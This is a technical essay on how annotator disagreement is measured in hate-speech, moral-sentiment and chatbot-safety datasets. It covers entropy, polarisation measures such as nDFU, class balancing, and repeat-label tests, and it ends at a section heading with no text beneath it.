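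A comment can appear to have medium disagreement even when people disagree about it almost as much as the scale allows. Suppose 40% of the population would choose one rating, 20% each would choose a second and a third, and 10% each would choose the remaining two. The true normalised entropy is 0.91. With three annotators, 8% of such comments would score zero, 53% would score 0.40 and 38% would score 0.68, all well below the true value.

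If researchers merged the five ratings into two, some disagreements between neighbouring ratings would disappear. The entropy of every three-label comment that remained contested would rise to 0.92. MHS would then have the same gap as MFTC, even though the annotators' opinions had not changed.

The average of 3.35 labels per comment may also overstate how many labels a typical comment has. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), MHS includes 70 reference comments with more than 200 annotations each. If the subset that van der Meer and colleagues used includes these comments with all their labels, they account for at least 14,000 of its 57,980 labels. The other comments would then average at most about 2.6 labels each, and a comment with two labels can only score 0 or 0.43.

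DICES has enough labels for a much smoother histogram, but "medium" covers a very wide range there, from 0.15 to 0.85. Three dissenters out of 73 are enough to lift a conversation above 0.15, while an even split between "safe" and "unsafe" scores only 0.63 if nobody is unsure. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) report in *DICES Dataset* that about 6% of the overall ratings were "unsure" in a companion set of 350 conversations. With 6% unsure and the rest evenly divided, the score is 0.80, which is still medium. DICES could therefore contain both nearly unanimous and deeply contested conversations with few scores outside the medium range.

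The way the overall safety label is derived also makes unanimity less likely. Annotators of the larger DICES set answered 24 detailed questions about each conversation, and Aroyo and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe for an annotator who answered "yes" to any of them. If a person had a 2% chance of answering "yes" to each question, independently of the others, the chance of an overall "unsafe" would be 38%. Real answers are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller, but people who agree on almost every question can still have different overall labels.

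### Choosing and balancing the items

None of the three datasets is a random sample of what people write. The DICES conversations come from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer, and Aroyo and colleagues drew the 990 conversations from groups with different degrees of potential harm. In a random sample of ordinary chatbot use, presumably far more conversations would be ones that everyone considers safe, so the peak at zero would be taller.

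In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used two classifiers to sort MHS comments into five groups by predicted hatefulness. They heavily oversampled three groups: relevant but not hateful, very hateful and extremely hateful. They also excluded annotators whose ratings were unusually erratic or severe, or who finished too quickly. These and other checks reduced the number of annotators from 11,143 to 8,472. The exclusions probably removed some careless disagreement, along with some sincere but unusual judgements.

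Most labels in the full MFTC corpus are "absent". In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) count a moral label in only 20.4% of the judgements about care and harm, and in 13.6% of those about loyalty and betrayal. After the corpus's makers had made their own selection, Van der Meer and colleagues discarded part of the non-moral class to balance each of their three tasks. This tends to remove tweets that everyone marked "absent", so the peak at zero shrinks and contested tweets make up a larger share of what is left.

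Balancing can distort the histogram much more than this if the annotators' labels determine each tweet's class. Hoover and colleagues counted a moral category as present if at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it, so a 2–2 tie counted as present. Suppose every tweet in a corpus has a 12% chance of being labelled "present" by each of four annotators. A researcher applies the same rule, then discards "absent" tweets at random until the two classes are equal in size.

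| Labels from four annotators | Entropy in bits | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 0 | 60% | 32% |
| 3–1 | 0.811 | 33% | 22% |
| 2–2 | 1 | 7% | 46% |

Ties become the most common result because the procedure keeps all of them and discards most of the other tweets. The balanced set has one peak at zero and a taller one at the maximum, even though every tweet in it was originally equally contested. Van der Meer and colleagues may have balanced their data by another rule, which would distort it differently. But a histogram of balanced data can't show how common contested tweets are in the original corpus.

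### Testing for a mixture

Few labels per tweet, a two-option scale and class balancing could together account for the shape of the MFTC histogram, but this explanation is unproven, and a real mixture may also be present. The share of tweets at zero can't show whether there is a mixture, because a single, suitably chosen level of disagreement can reproduce almost any such share. With four annotators, the ratio of 2–2 splits to 3–1 splits provides a further clue.

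Here are four imaginary datasets with four labels per item, all with about 60% of their items at zero:

| True label shares | 4–0 | 3–1 | 2–2 | Ratio of 2–2 to 3–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item 88/12 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 0.20 |
| 60% of items 98/2, 40% of items 50/50 | 60.3% | 24.5% | 15.1% | 0.62 |
| A smooth range from clear to contested | 59.9% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 0.42 |
| 72% of items 94/6, 28% of items 50/50 | 59.7% | 28.4% | 11.9% | 0.42 |

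The first two are easy to tell apart. If every item is fairly clear, dissenting labels are spread thinly across the dataset, and two rarely fall on the same item. In the mixture, most of the dissent falls on the evenly divided items, where 2–2 splits are common. The ratio is about three times as high in the mixture, although the peaks at zero are the same height.

The last two rows show the limit of the test. One dataset has a continuous range of items and the other has two separate groups, but their results are almost identical. If d is the probability that two randomly chosen people disagree about an item, then with four annotators the expected share of 2–2 splits is 1.5 times the average of d², and the expected share of 3–1 splits is twice the average of d minus twice the average of d². The histogram therefore shows the average of d and how much d varies between items, but not whether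 d varies smoothly or falls into two clumps. With three annotators, the histogram has only two bars, so it shows only the average.

Labels from more annotators would make the two datasets easier to tell apart, but only gradually. With six annotators, 3–3 splits would make up 8.0% of items in the smooth dataset and 9.0% in the one with two groups, and detecting that difference reliably would take thousands of items. MFTC has only 301 tweets with six or more annotators.

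### The beta-binomial fit

A beta-binomial model turns this comparison into a general test. It assumes that each item has its own probability p of receiving the label "present", and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The probability that k of an item's n annotators choose "present" is then

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b),

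where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n, and B is the beta function, which normalises the curve. The smooth dataset in the table has a = 0.5 and b = 2.2. Because n can differ between items, a single fit can use tweets with three, four and five labels. It also uses more information than the entropies do, because it distinguishes four "present" labels from four "absent" ones.

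The fit estimates how much the items differ. A convenient summary is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), which is close to 0 when every item has nearly the same p and close to 1 when nearly every item is unanimous. The fit can then be compared with that of an ordinary binomial model, in which p is the same for every item. If the beta-binomial fits hardly any better, there is little reason to think that the items differ at all. If it fits clearly better, they probably do, but the variation could still be smooth. Evidence for two groups requires a third model, such as a mixture of two binomials, that predicts the counts for new items better than the beta-binomial does.

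Existing agreement figures count against the strictest version of the null case, in which every item has the same p. For two labels and a large dataset, Krippendorff's alpha equals ρ under this model, and both are zero in that case. Ren and colleagues found low to moderate alphas for all five moral foundations, the paired virtues and vices into which the corpus groups its categories. Their figures don't carry over directly to the balanced two-label tasks, because they used three labels (virtue, vice and absent) and the whole corpus, but tweets that all had the same label probabilities would not produce these alphas.

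A positive alpha doesn't establish bimodal agreement, though. Suppose half of the items split 88/12 in favour of "present" and the other half split 88/12 in favour of "absent". Alpha is 0.58 because the two halves have different majority labels, but every item has the same true entropy. The ratio of 2–2 to 3–1 splits is still 0.20 because it doesn't depend on which label is in the majority. Like alpha, the ρ from a beta-binomial fit reflects differences in which label items favour as well as in how contested they are, so the useful result is the distribution of entropy that the fitted curve implies.

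### What a test on MFTC would need

The test should start from the unbalanced corpus, because balancing can create what looks like overwhelming evidence of a mixture. In the balancing example, the ratio of 2–2 to 3–1 splits rises from 0.20 to 2.1 although the tweets are identical. Most tweets with exactly four labels are about the 2016 US presidential election or #MeToo, and nearly all those with five are about Black Lives Matter. A result based on tweets with four or five labels may not hold for the other four topics, where most tweets have only three.

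Testing each topic separately also makes sense, because moral categories vary in frequency between topics. Hoover and colleagues report that the majority label was degradation for about 2% of the All Lives Matter tweets and 14% of the Hurricane Sandy tweets. The pooled data could look like a mixture of clear and contested items when it is partly a mixture of topics. Ren and colleagues found that the annotators also formed separate clusters, which had labelled largely different tweets, so a difference between topics may be a difference between the people who labelled them.

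Both the ratio and the beta-binomial model treat an item's annotators as interchangeable and independent. MFTC departs from this in ways that push the result in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues predicted individual labels better when they gave each annotator a fixed tendency towards particular answers. Such tendencies lower the ratio, so they could hide a real mixture. If one of four annotators marks 39% of the tweets as "present" and the other three mark 3% each, the average is still 12%, but the ratio drops from 0.20 to 0.08 because the same person is usually the lone dissenter.

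Discussion between annotators could have the reverse effect. Early in the project, Hoover and colleagues had annotators discuss their disagreements and change labels if necessary. An annotator who disagrees alone probably gives way more readily than one with an ally, so 3–1 splits would become 4–0 more often than 2–2 splits would disappear. This would enlarge the peak at zero and raise the ratio, even if all the tweets had been equally contested beforehand.

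Researchers can use DICES to check the method before relying on it. Aroyo and colleagues point out that its many labels let researchers resample the data at more typical sizes. They could merge "unsure" with "unsafe", draw four labels at random for each conversation, apply the test, and compare the result with that from the full set of about 73 labels. If four labels made DICES look as divided as MFTC while the full set showed a smooth range, the artefact would be a much more plausible explanation for the apparent division in MFTC too.

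The MHS reference comments, which have more than 200 labels each, allow a similar check on a five-point scale. They are a less typical sample because Sachdeva and colleagues picked them as the best examples of seven levels of hatefulness, ten for each level, so people may well agree about them more than about ordinary comments. They could still show how much a histogram of three labels differs from one of hundreds, and whether ratings with high entropy are scattered across the scale or clustered in two opposed groups.

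## Telling two opposed camps from scattered disagreement

Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings are, so it can't show whether people who disagree about an item form two camps. An even split between 1 and 5 has the same entropy as one between 3 and 4. If two of ten annotators choose each rating on a five-point scale, the entropy reaches its maximum of 2.32 bits, although there are no camps. A search for polarised items that picks those with the highest entropy will therefore turn up scattered ratings first.

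### Measuring a second peak

Pavlopoulos and Likas (2022), in *Distance from Unimodality for the Assessment of Opinion Polarization*, proposed a measure based on the shape of the histogram. A histogram has a single peak, or is unimodal, if its bars never get taller as one moves away from the tallest bar, the mode. Distance from unimodality (DFU) is the largest single rise that breaks this rule. If fᵢ is the share of annotators who chose rating i, and m is the mode, the possible rises are

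fᵢ − fᵢ₋₁ for ratings above m, and fᵢ − fᵢ₊₁ for ratings below m.

DFU is the largest of these, or zero if none is positive. It can't exceed the height of the mode, so *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language* (Pavlopoulos and Likas, 2024) divides DFU by that height to get a score from 0 to 1, called nDFU.

Suppose the shares for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.1. The mode is 1, and the only rise is from 0 at rating 3 to 0.3 at rating 4. DFU is therefore 0.3, and nDFU is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. When five people choose 1 and five choose 5, the rise equals the mode's share, so nDFU is 1. When five choose 3 and five choose 4, there is no rise, so nDFU is 0, as it is for the uniform spread. The 2024 paper says in passing that uniform distributions score 1, but this contradicts its own formula and the 2022 paper.

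A score of 1 doesn't guarantee exactly two camps, because three equal groups at 1, 3 and 5 get the same score. When two ratings tie for the mode, the score can depend on which one counts as the mode. If the lower one is used, the ratings 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 score 1, but their mirror image, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, scores 0.5. The formulas printed in both papers leave out ratings at the ends of the scale, where camps are quite likely to be. *Are we chasing ghosts?* gives a version that covers every rating.

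### How far apart the camps have to be

A simpler option is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean rating. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, use it to measure how much people disagree, dividing by n − 1 because the annotators are a sample. Variance takes the distance between ratings into account, but one person at the far end of the scale can raise it more than two evenly matched camps do. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore add an opposition index:

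2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

On a five-point scale, P_low is the share of annotators who chose 1 or 2, P_high is the share who chose 4 or 5, and P_mid is the share who chose 3. The index is 1 when half of the annotators are on each side and 0 when one side is empty.

The measures rank the same ten ratings very differently:

| Ratings from ten annotators | Entropy in bits | Variance | nDFU | Opposition index |
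|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 1s, five 5s | 1 | 4.44 | 1 | 1 |
| Five 2s, five 4s | 1 | 1.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Five 1s, five 3s | 1 | 1.11 | 1 | 0 |
| Five 3s, five 4s | 1 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Two of each rating | 2.32 | 2.22 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Nine 1s, one 5 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Only nDFU gives the uniform spread a score of zero. The opposition index gives it 0.64 because 40% of the annotators are on each side, even though they don't cluster there. But nDFU scores five 1s and five 3s as fully polarised, while the opposition index gives them zero.

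Polarisation researchers also disagree about such cases. Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, asked 60 researchers to score 15 histograms from 0 (not at all polarised) to 100 (completely polarised). Of the 44 whose explanations could be analysed, 77% mentioned clusters, 43% extreme positions, 39% the distance between opinions and only 16% a balance between the sides. Koudenburg and colleagues fitted an index to the scores. The best fit gave no weight to pairs of people on the same side of the neutral point, or to pairs in which one person was neutral, so five 1s and five 3s score 0, as they do on the opposition index. A uniform spread scores 46 out of 100, not far below the 54 for equal camps at 2 and 4.

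Despite these differences, nDFU correlates at 0.90 with the experts' average scores. But the test used only fifteen histograms, and a high correlation across them doesn't show how to treat a uniform spread.

The choice of measure can determine the result. *Quantifying Polarization* (Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) applied several measures to the estimated political leanings of commenters in 117,457 YouTube comment sections. Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which is based on skewness and kurtosis, put 78% of the sections above its usual threshold for two peaks. Hartigan's dip test, which compares the data with the closest single-peaked distribution, found significant evidence of more than one peak in 3%. Only 1% crossed the threshold on Van der Eijk's agreement measure, which depends on the distance between peaks. They conclude that no measure is best for every purpose, though the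 bimodality coefficient did badly on skewed data with a single peak.

### Second peaks that appear by chance

A typical labelled item has about five annotators, whereas a YouTube comment section can contain hundreds of people. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that standard tests for two peaks are unstable and have little power with so few annotators. The dip statistic also depends strongly on sample size, so Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) propose a standardised version in *Z-Dip*.

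nDFU needs no minimum sample beyond three people, but it is unreliable in small samples too. Suppose a population's opinions are spread evenly over a five-point scale, so that the true nDFU is 0. Five randomly chosen annotators will produce a positive score 65% of the time, with an average of 0.36. With three annotators the average is 0.48, and a third of items get the maximum score of 1. The ratings 1, 3 and 5, for example, look like three separate peaks. A small sample makes entropy too low on average, but it makes the nDFU of scattered opinions too high.

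Pavlopoulos and Likas suggest that nDFU works even with ten or fewer labels per item, because its correlation with expert judgement stays high when they use only a few experts' scores. But those experts were judging histograms that each contained 100 opinions, so the test doesn't show how well nDFU works on histograms of five or ten labels.

The opposition index has a similar problem. If a population splits 80/20 between the two ends of the scale, its index is 0.4. Four annotators drawn from it will split 2–2 about 15% of the time, which gives an index of 1.

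This may explain part of a result from Zhang and Çöltekin, who trained models to predict ratings from the text alone, on datasets of offensive language, hate speech and toxicity with about 4, 11 and 5 annotators per item. For items with an observed index near 1, the models' predictions tended to stay around 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such items are rare in the training data, that careless ratings inflate some scores, and that some opposition comes from the annotators' backgrounds, which the text doesn't reveal. If many of the highest scores arose by chance from which annotators were sampled, a prediction well below 1 may also be closer to the population's true value than the observed score is.

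### Finding camps in yes-or-no labels

nDFU is always zero for labels with two options. One option is the mode, the other can't be more popular than the mode, and there is no rating between them from which a second peak could rise. A comment that five people call hateful and five call harmless scores 0, as does one on which all ten agree. The moral tweets, labelled "present" or "absent", therefore can't register on nDFU at all.

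Evidence of two camps has to come from several items on which the same people keep ending up on the same side, because a single binary item can't reveal them. This fits *Polarization as Probabilistic Dependence* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre), which defines polarisation as the degree of statistical dependence between people's attributes. When labels are polarised in this sense, knowing how someone labelled one comment helps predict how they will label another.

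*Whose Opinions Matter?* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2021) tested for such a pattern with six volunteers, who all labelled the same 1,120 tweets about Brexit. Three were first- or second-generation immigrants or students from developing countries, with a Muslim background. The other three were researchers with a Western background and experience of labelling text. For hate speech, Cohen-style agreement between pairs was 0.52 to 0.66 within the first group and 0.41 to 0.45 within the second, but only 0.20 to 0.28 when the pair came from different groups.

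To score individual tweets, they use a polarisation index (P-index), which is high when people agree within their groups but the groups disagree with each other. For two options, the agreement among a set of people is a = (2p − 1)², where p is the share who chose one of the labels. It is 1 if they are unanimous and 0 if they are evenly split. The P-index is the average agreement within the groups, multiplied by 1 minus the agreement among everyone. (The paper prints the agreement formula upside down, as 1 minus this quantity, but its worked examples use the version given here.)

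| "Hateful" votes in two groups of three | Entropy in bits | P-index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

The index separates cases with the same entropy. A tweet describing a refugee as a murderer and terrorist scored 1, because all three members of the immigrant group called it hateful and none of the researchers did. But a lone dissenter in either group produces a score of 0.31, so a moderate average across a dataset is weak evidence of opposed camps.

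When nothing is known about the annotators, Akhtar and colleagues suggest trying every division into two groups and keeping the one with the highest average P-index. This can be tested on the Brexit data, where the real groups are known. Of the ten ways to divide the six annotators into two groups of three, the real division had the highest average for hate speech (0.14, against at most 0.09 for the others), aggressiveness and offensiveness. For stereotypes, another division scored slightly higher, at 0.15 against 0.14, probably because one annotator in the researcher group agreed more with the immigrant group than with the other researchers.

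The search will always return some division, even if the labels are random, so the groups need confirmation from other items or from information about the annotators. The number of possible divisions also grows quickly with the number of annotators, reaching about 4.2 million for the 23 annotators of the moral tweets. Many annotators in such datasets also have few items in common. Even a stable pattern may only mean that some people apply a label more readily than others. Two camps with different ideas of what is hateful should each object to some tweets that the other accepts.

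### Removing polarised items before training

Inconsistent majority labels are especially likely for polarised items. If 49% of annotators rate a post 5 for toxicity and 51% rate it 1, the post is labelled civil, but replacing a few annotators could change the label to toxic. Pavlopoulos and Likas consider such labels noise that confuses a classifier. In 2022 they suggested removing items whose ratings have more than one peak, and in 2024 they tested a way of keeping these items out of the "toxic" and "civil" classes during training.

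They moved posts with an nDFU above a chosen threshold into a third class, "polarised". They then trained a classifier on all three classes, using text features from the language model BERT. At test time they ignored the third class and took whichever of "toxic" and "civil" had the higher score. They compared this with the same kind of classifier trained on only those two classes, with every post labelled by majority vote.

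| Dataset | Training posts | Labels per post | Macro F1 with two classes | Macro F1 with the third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on news sites | 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia discussions, from Wulczyn and colleagues | 2,000 | 8.4 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Attitudes, a study of annotators' beliefs | 313 | 5.6 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

All three improvements were statistically significant, but two were gains of only one point, and the six-point gain came from by far the smallest dataset. Pavlopoulos and Likas chose the threshold, usually between 0.4 and 0.5, by testing on posts with an nDFU of zero. They report that the benefit was smaller on posts whose ratings had more than one peak.

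Deleting the polarised posts outright improved accuracy less. Pavlopoulos and Likas removed 35% of the training posts from the news comments and 50% from the other two datasets. Performance stayed the same on the Wikipedia and Attitudes data, so the main benefit there was faster training. In an earlier experiment from 2019, Akhtar and colleagues deleted the tweets with the highest P-index and repeated the rest, with more copies of the less polarised ones. This generally improved a simpler classifier's detection of sexist, racist and homophobic tweets.

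All of these methods discard disagreement that may be a minority's judgement. For example, Pavlopoulos and Likas examined news comments that five Black annotators, five LGBTQ annotators and a control group of five had relabelled. One post described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. The LGBTQ annotators found it toxic, but the control group did not. If the other ten annotators all called such a post civil, its nDFU would be 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 would then keep it out of both ordinary classes, and the classifier would lose an example of language that one of the targeted groups considers toxic.

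More generally, if a minority share s of annotators chooses one rating and everyone else chooses another that is not adjacent to it, nDFU is s/(1 − s). A threshold of 0.4 therefore removes an item once the minority reaches about 29%. Below that, the item stays in the training data with the majority's label, so the minority's label is left out in both cases.

The reported F1 scores can't settle this objection, because they are calculated against the majority label. A classifier's F1 could rise even as it got worse at recognising what a minority finds offensive. Pavlopoulos and Likas acknowledge that ignoring polarised items may reinforce existing biases. They suggest using disagreement between groups to find topics that need more annotators, possibly from the groups concerned. Akhtar and colleagues also moved away from deletion in 2021, instead training a separate model on each group's labels.

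With five to eight labels per item, some second peaks come from chance or careless ratings rather than from a suppressed minority view, and removing the affected items may do little harm. But nDFU doesn't distinguish these items from ones with two opposed camps, so a filter that uses nDFU alone will remove both.

### Which groups account for the split

To find out who is on each side, Pavlopoulos and Likas propose a condition they call a posteriori unimodality. A characteristic such as gender explains an item's polarisation if the nDFU of all the ratings is above zero but falls to zero within every group. One careless annotator can make the condition fail by creating a second peak within a group. Small groups can also easily meet it by chance. Three people drawn from a population with evenly spread ratings have a 38% chance of an nDFU of zero.

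*Are we chasing ghosts?* examines whether any grouping could meet this standard. For each item, it searches the possible groups of three or more annotators for the lowest nDFU, which it calls inherent polarisation. If this score is above zero, every such group has a second peak in its ratings. The paper reports that this is common in Kumar and Sap, two toxicity datasets with five or six annotators per item, but never happens in DICES, the chatbot safety dataset. It suggests that small samples may lack members of the group that would explain the split, and that DICES is also less polarised.

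However, the number of annotators alone is enough to explain the DICES result. Any three people whose ratings leave no gap on the scale form a group with an nDFU of zero. Any five people include such a trio when there are three options, and any seven do when there are five. DICES has three options and around 73 or 123 annotators per conversation, so its inherent polarisation has to be zero however they rate it.

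For five annotators on a five-point scale, the formula gives a value above zero only if they split 2–2–1 over the ratings 1, 3 and 5. Two clear camps never produce a value above zero, because one of them must contain at least three people. By this definition, polarisation that no grouping explains indicates scattered opinions rather than two hidden camps. Such splits should also be fairly unusual, so it is unclear why the paper finds them common.

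When researchers pool the ratings of many items to make up for small samples, opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose women rate one comment 5 and men rate it 1, while on another comment the ratings are reversed. Gender completely explains the split on each comment. But once the ratings are pooled, both men and women have half of their ratings at 1 and half at 5, so gender appears to explain nothing.

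The paper's own measure, apunim, therefore calculates nDFU for each item separately and averages the results afterwards. It takes only items with a positive nDFU and compares a real group with random groups of the same size:

apunim = (average nDFU within the real group − average nDFU within random groups) / (1 − average nDFU within random groups)

If women's average is 0.2 and that of random groups is 0.4, apunim is −0.33. A negative score means that the group is less divided than expected by chance, as a camp should be. The paper's text reverses the meaning of the signs, treating a positive score as disagreement with the other annotators. This contradicts the formula, which the interpretation below follows.

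To test whether a score could be due to chance, the paper divides the annotators at random 100 times and compares the resulting scores with the real one, using a one-sample t-test corrected for testing several groups. The t-test checks whether the average random score differs from the real score, so with enough random divisions, even a trivial difference can become statistically significant. A permutation test would avoid this problem because it counts how many random scores are as extreme as the real one. The paper reports that one was tried but was too slow.

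These are the scores for gender and race, with an asterisk for those the paper reports as significant at the 5% level:

| Group | DICES, 350 conversations | DICES, 990 conversations | Sap | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.019 | 0.028* | 0.091* | 0.042 |
| Women | 0.022 | −0.025* | −0.244* | −0.037 |
| Black | −0.043* | 0.091* | no result | 0.207* |
| Asian | 0.066* | 0.011 | no result | 0.073 |
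| Latino or Hispanic | −0.003 | −0.133* | no result | 0.026 |
| White | −0.020 | −0.120* | 0.000 | −0.044 |

The paper concludes that gender and race are consistent causes of polarisation, but the table only partly supports this. Gender is significant in two of the four datasets. In both, women were less divided than random groups and men were more divided. If men and women had formed two opposed camps, both should have been less divided than random groups. Race is significant in three datasets, but the sign of the score for Black annotators changes between the two sets of DICES conversations. The clearest result is that women in the Sap data agreed with one another more than chance would predict on comments that divided the annotators as a whole.

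Some of the more striking scores are based on little data. Transgender annotators in the Kumar dataset had the highest significant score, 0.532, but their support count was only 31, compared with 2,070 for women. In the same dataset, scores rose steadily with the importance of religion to the annotator, from −0.107 for "not important" to 0.060 for "very important", but only the −0.107 was significant.

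The paper's finding that about 20 annotators per item are enough comes from repeatedly drawing random samples of different sizes and measuring how much the average nDFU varied between them. Only DICES has enough annotators to test larger samples, and most of its conversations are not polarised, so more divided material might need more annotators. The experiment also measures only how stable the estimates are, not whether they are too high on average.

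Twenty annotators may also be too few for studying a small group. If a group makes up 10% of the annotators, an item with 20 labels will have only two from that group on average, and the paper's method needs at least three. Recruiting a fixed number of people from each group avoids this problem without requiring a much larger total. The news comments, for example, were labelled by five Black, five LGBTQ and five control annotators.

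## When disagreement reflects subjectivity, and when error or ambiguity

People often infer from high entropy that a task is subjective. This inference holds only if annotators meant the labels they gave, were judging the same thing and would still differ a month later, and if the contested items are typical of the task. An item can have maximum entropy when any of these conditions is false, even if hundreds of people have labelled it and sampling error is negligible.

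### Four comments that split 5–5

Suppose ten people judge whether each of four comments is offensive, and every comment splits 5–5.

An even split on a single comment can come from careless clicking. Ten people who choose at random between two labels split 5–5 about 25% of the time. But carelessness has to be very common to have this effect often. If each person had a 50% chance of clicking at random on a plainly harmless comment, and otherwise labelled it correctly, the comment would split 5–5 only about 6% of the time.

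*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes another comment, in which the writer promises to take a "bitch" out. This could be a threat to a woman or a plan to walk a dog, and all ten annotators might agree on which if they could see the rest of the conversation.

The next comment is a crude joke. All ten people agree on what it means and how nasty it is, and they share the same concept of offensiveness, but five of them have a lower threshold for calling something offensive.

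The last comment is "I hate boomers", which Khurana and colleagues also discuss. Its meaning is clear, but people differ over whether boomers count as a target of hate speech. Five annotators think contempt for a generation is as bad as contempt for an ethnic group, and five don't, so the split comes from their values.

*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) defines subjectivity as variation in how individuals conceive a construct, the thing researchers want to measure, such as offensiveness. The variation has to come from the individuals, not from something external to them. Only the joke and the remark about boomers fit this definition. *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* (Basile, 2020) similarly calls a task objective if judgements depend only on the thing judged, apart from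 a little noise, and subjective if they also depend on who is judging.

### Thresholds and values in one model

Narimanzadeh and colleagues describe an annotator's judgement as a weighted sum. Each comment has features X₁, X₂ and so on, such as the amount of swearing. Each person gives the features weights ω₁, ω₂ and so on, and perceives the comment's offensiveness as

θ = Σ Xₖωₖ.

The person then calls the comment offensive if θ is above a personal threshold. People with different values have different weights, while people who differ only in strictness differ only in their thresholds.

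Suppose one comment scores 3 for swearing and 0 for contempt towards a group, and another scores 0 and 3.

| Annotator | Weight on swearing | Weight on contempt | Threshold | Swearing comment | Contempt comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.4, offensive | 1.8, not offensive |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4, offensive | 1.8, offensive |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.8, not offensive | 2.4, offensive |

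Annotators B and C both reject the contempt comment, which A accepts. B is simply stricter than A, whereas C cares about different things. This difference only becomes clear from the swearing comment, which A rejects and C accepts.

Asking which of the two comments is worse also separates the cases. A and B both choose the swearing comment, because comparisons don't depend on thresholds, and C chooses the other. This is one reason Narimanzadeh and colleagues prefer comparisons to yes-or-no labels. However, they assume that opinions cluster around a single meaningful average and treat that average as the truth, so they see subjectivity as a source of measurement error and don't want to preserve the disagreement. One can therefore accept their definition without keeping individual labels.

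The four causes of a 5–5 split should leave different traces once researchers collect more than one label per person:

| Cause | The same person labels the item again | Explanations | The same people on other items | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless clicking | The label often changes | Missing, or unrelated to the label | No pattern | No pattern, unless one group is more careless |
| Two readings | The label changes if the person notices the other reading | Describe different situations | Little pattern | A pattern if some groups know the context |
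| Different thresholds | Stable, except close to the person's threshold | Mention the same features but differ on whether they are enough | The same people are always stricter | Some groups may be stricter |
| Different values | Stable | Appeal to different features | Each side objects to items the other accepts | Groups may oppose each other |

These are expectations, and the evidence for them is mixed.

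### Repeat labels from the same person

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, propose comparing agreement between annotators with each annotator's agreement with themselves. If annotators disagree with one another but each gives the same label when they see an item again, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation is poor.

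Sixteen people labelled 50 items from each of four tasks, then labelled the same items again two weeks later. All the items were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. On average, people repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and agreed with another person 66.7% of the time.

The gap between these figures measures lasting differences between people. If someone calls an item offensive with probability p on each occasion, two of that person's labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Labels from two different people differ more often on average, by twice the variance of p across people. Here, different people disagreed 33.3% of the time and individuals contradicted themselves 25.8% of the time, so lasting differences account for about 7.5 of the 33.3 points, or 23% of the disagreement, and individual inconsistency accounts for the rest.

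| Task | Disagreement between people | Disagreement with oneself | Share from lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 19% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 34% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 18% |

The largest share is for a task that researchers usually consider objective. With so few people and items, the ranking could easily change, and all four shares are too high if people remembered their first answers. Still, the figures don't support the common belief that judgements about offensiveness and sentiment are more subjective than judgements about language. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected that pattern but didn't find it.

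Their wider test also failed. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and these categories had no significant relation to the two kinds of agreement. But the researchers' agreement with each other on the categories was limited, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.02 to 0.47 across tasks. No measure could have matched such unreliable categories well, so the result casts as much doubt on experts' ability to spot subjectivity as on the usefulness of repeat labels.

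Sincere judgements can be unstable, so a person who changes a label isn't necessarily careless. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert annotated each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73, but the functions were not, at 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had designed the seven categories, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes, and an inattentive reader probably wouldn't have placed the boundaries so consistently. The study covers only one reader, on an unusually interpretive task.

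Early disagreement does not always last. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. On a subset of 250 texts, the correlations between pairs of annotators were all weaker than 0.25. When two of the annotators scored these texts again, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68. Each annotator's new scores correlated less strongly with their own earlier ones (0.58 and 0.42), which suggests that both had changed how they used the scale.

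Stable labels have their own weakness as evidence, because someone who has misunderstood the instructions will repeat the same mistake every time.

### What annotators' explanations reveal

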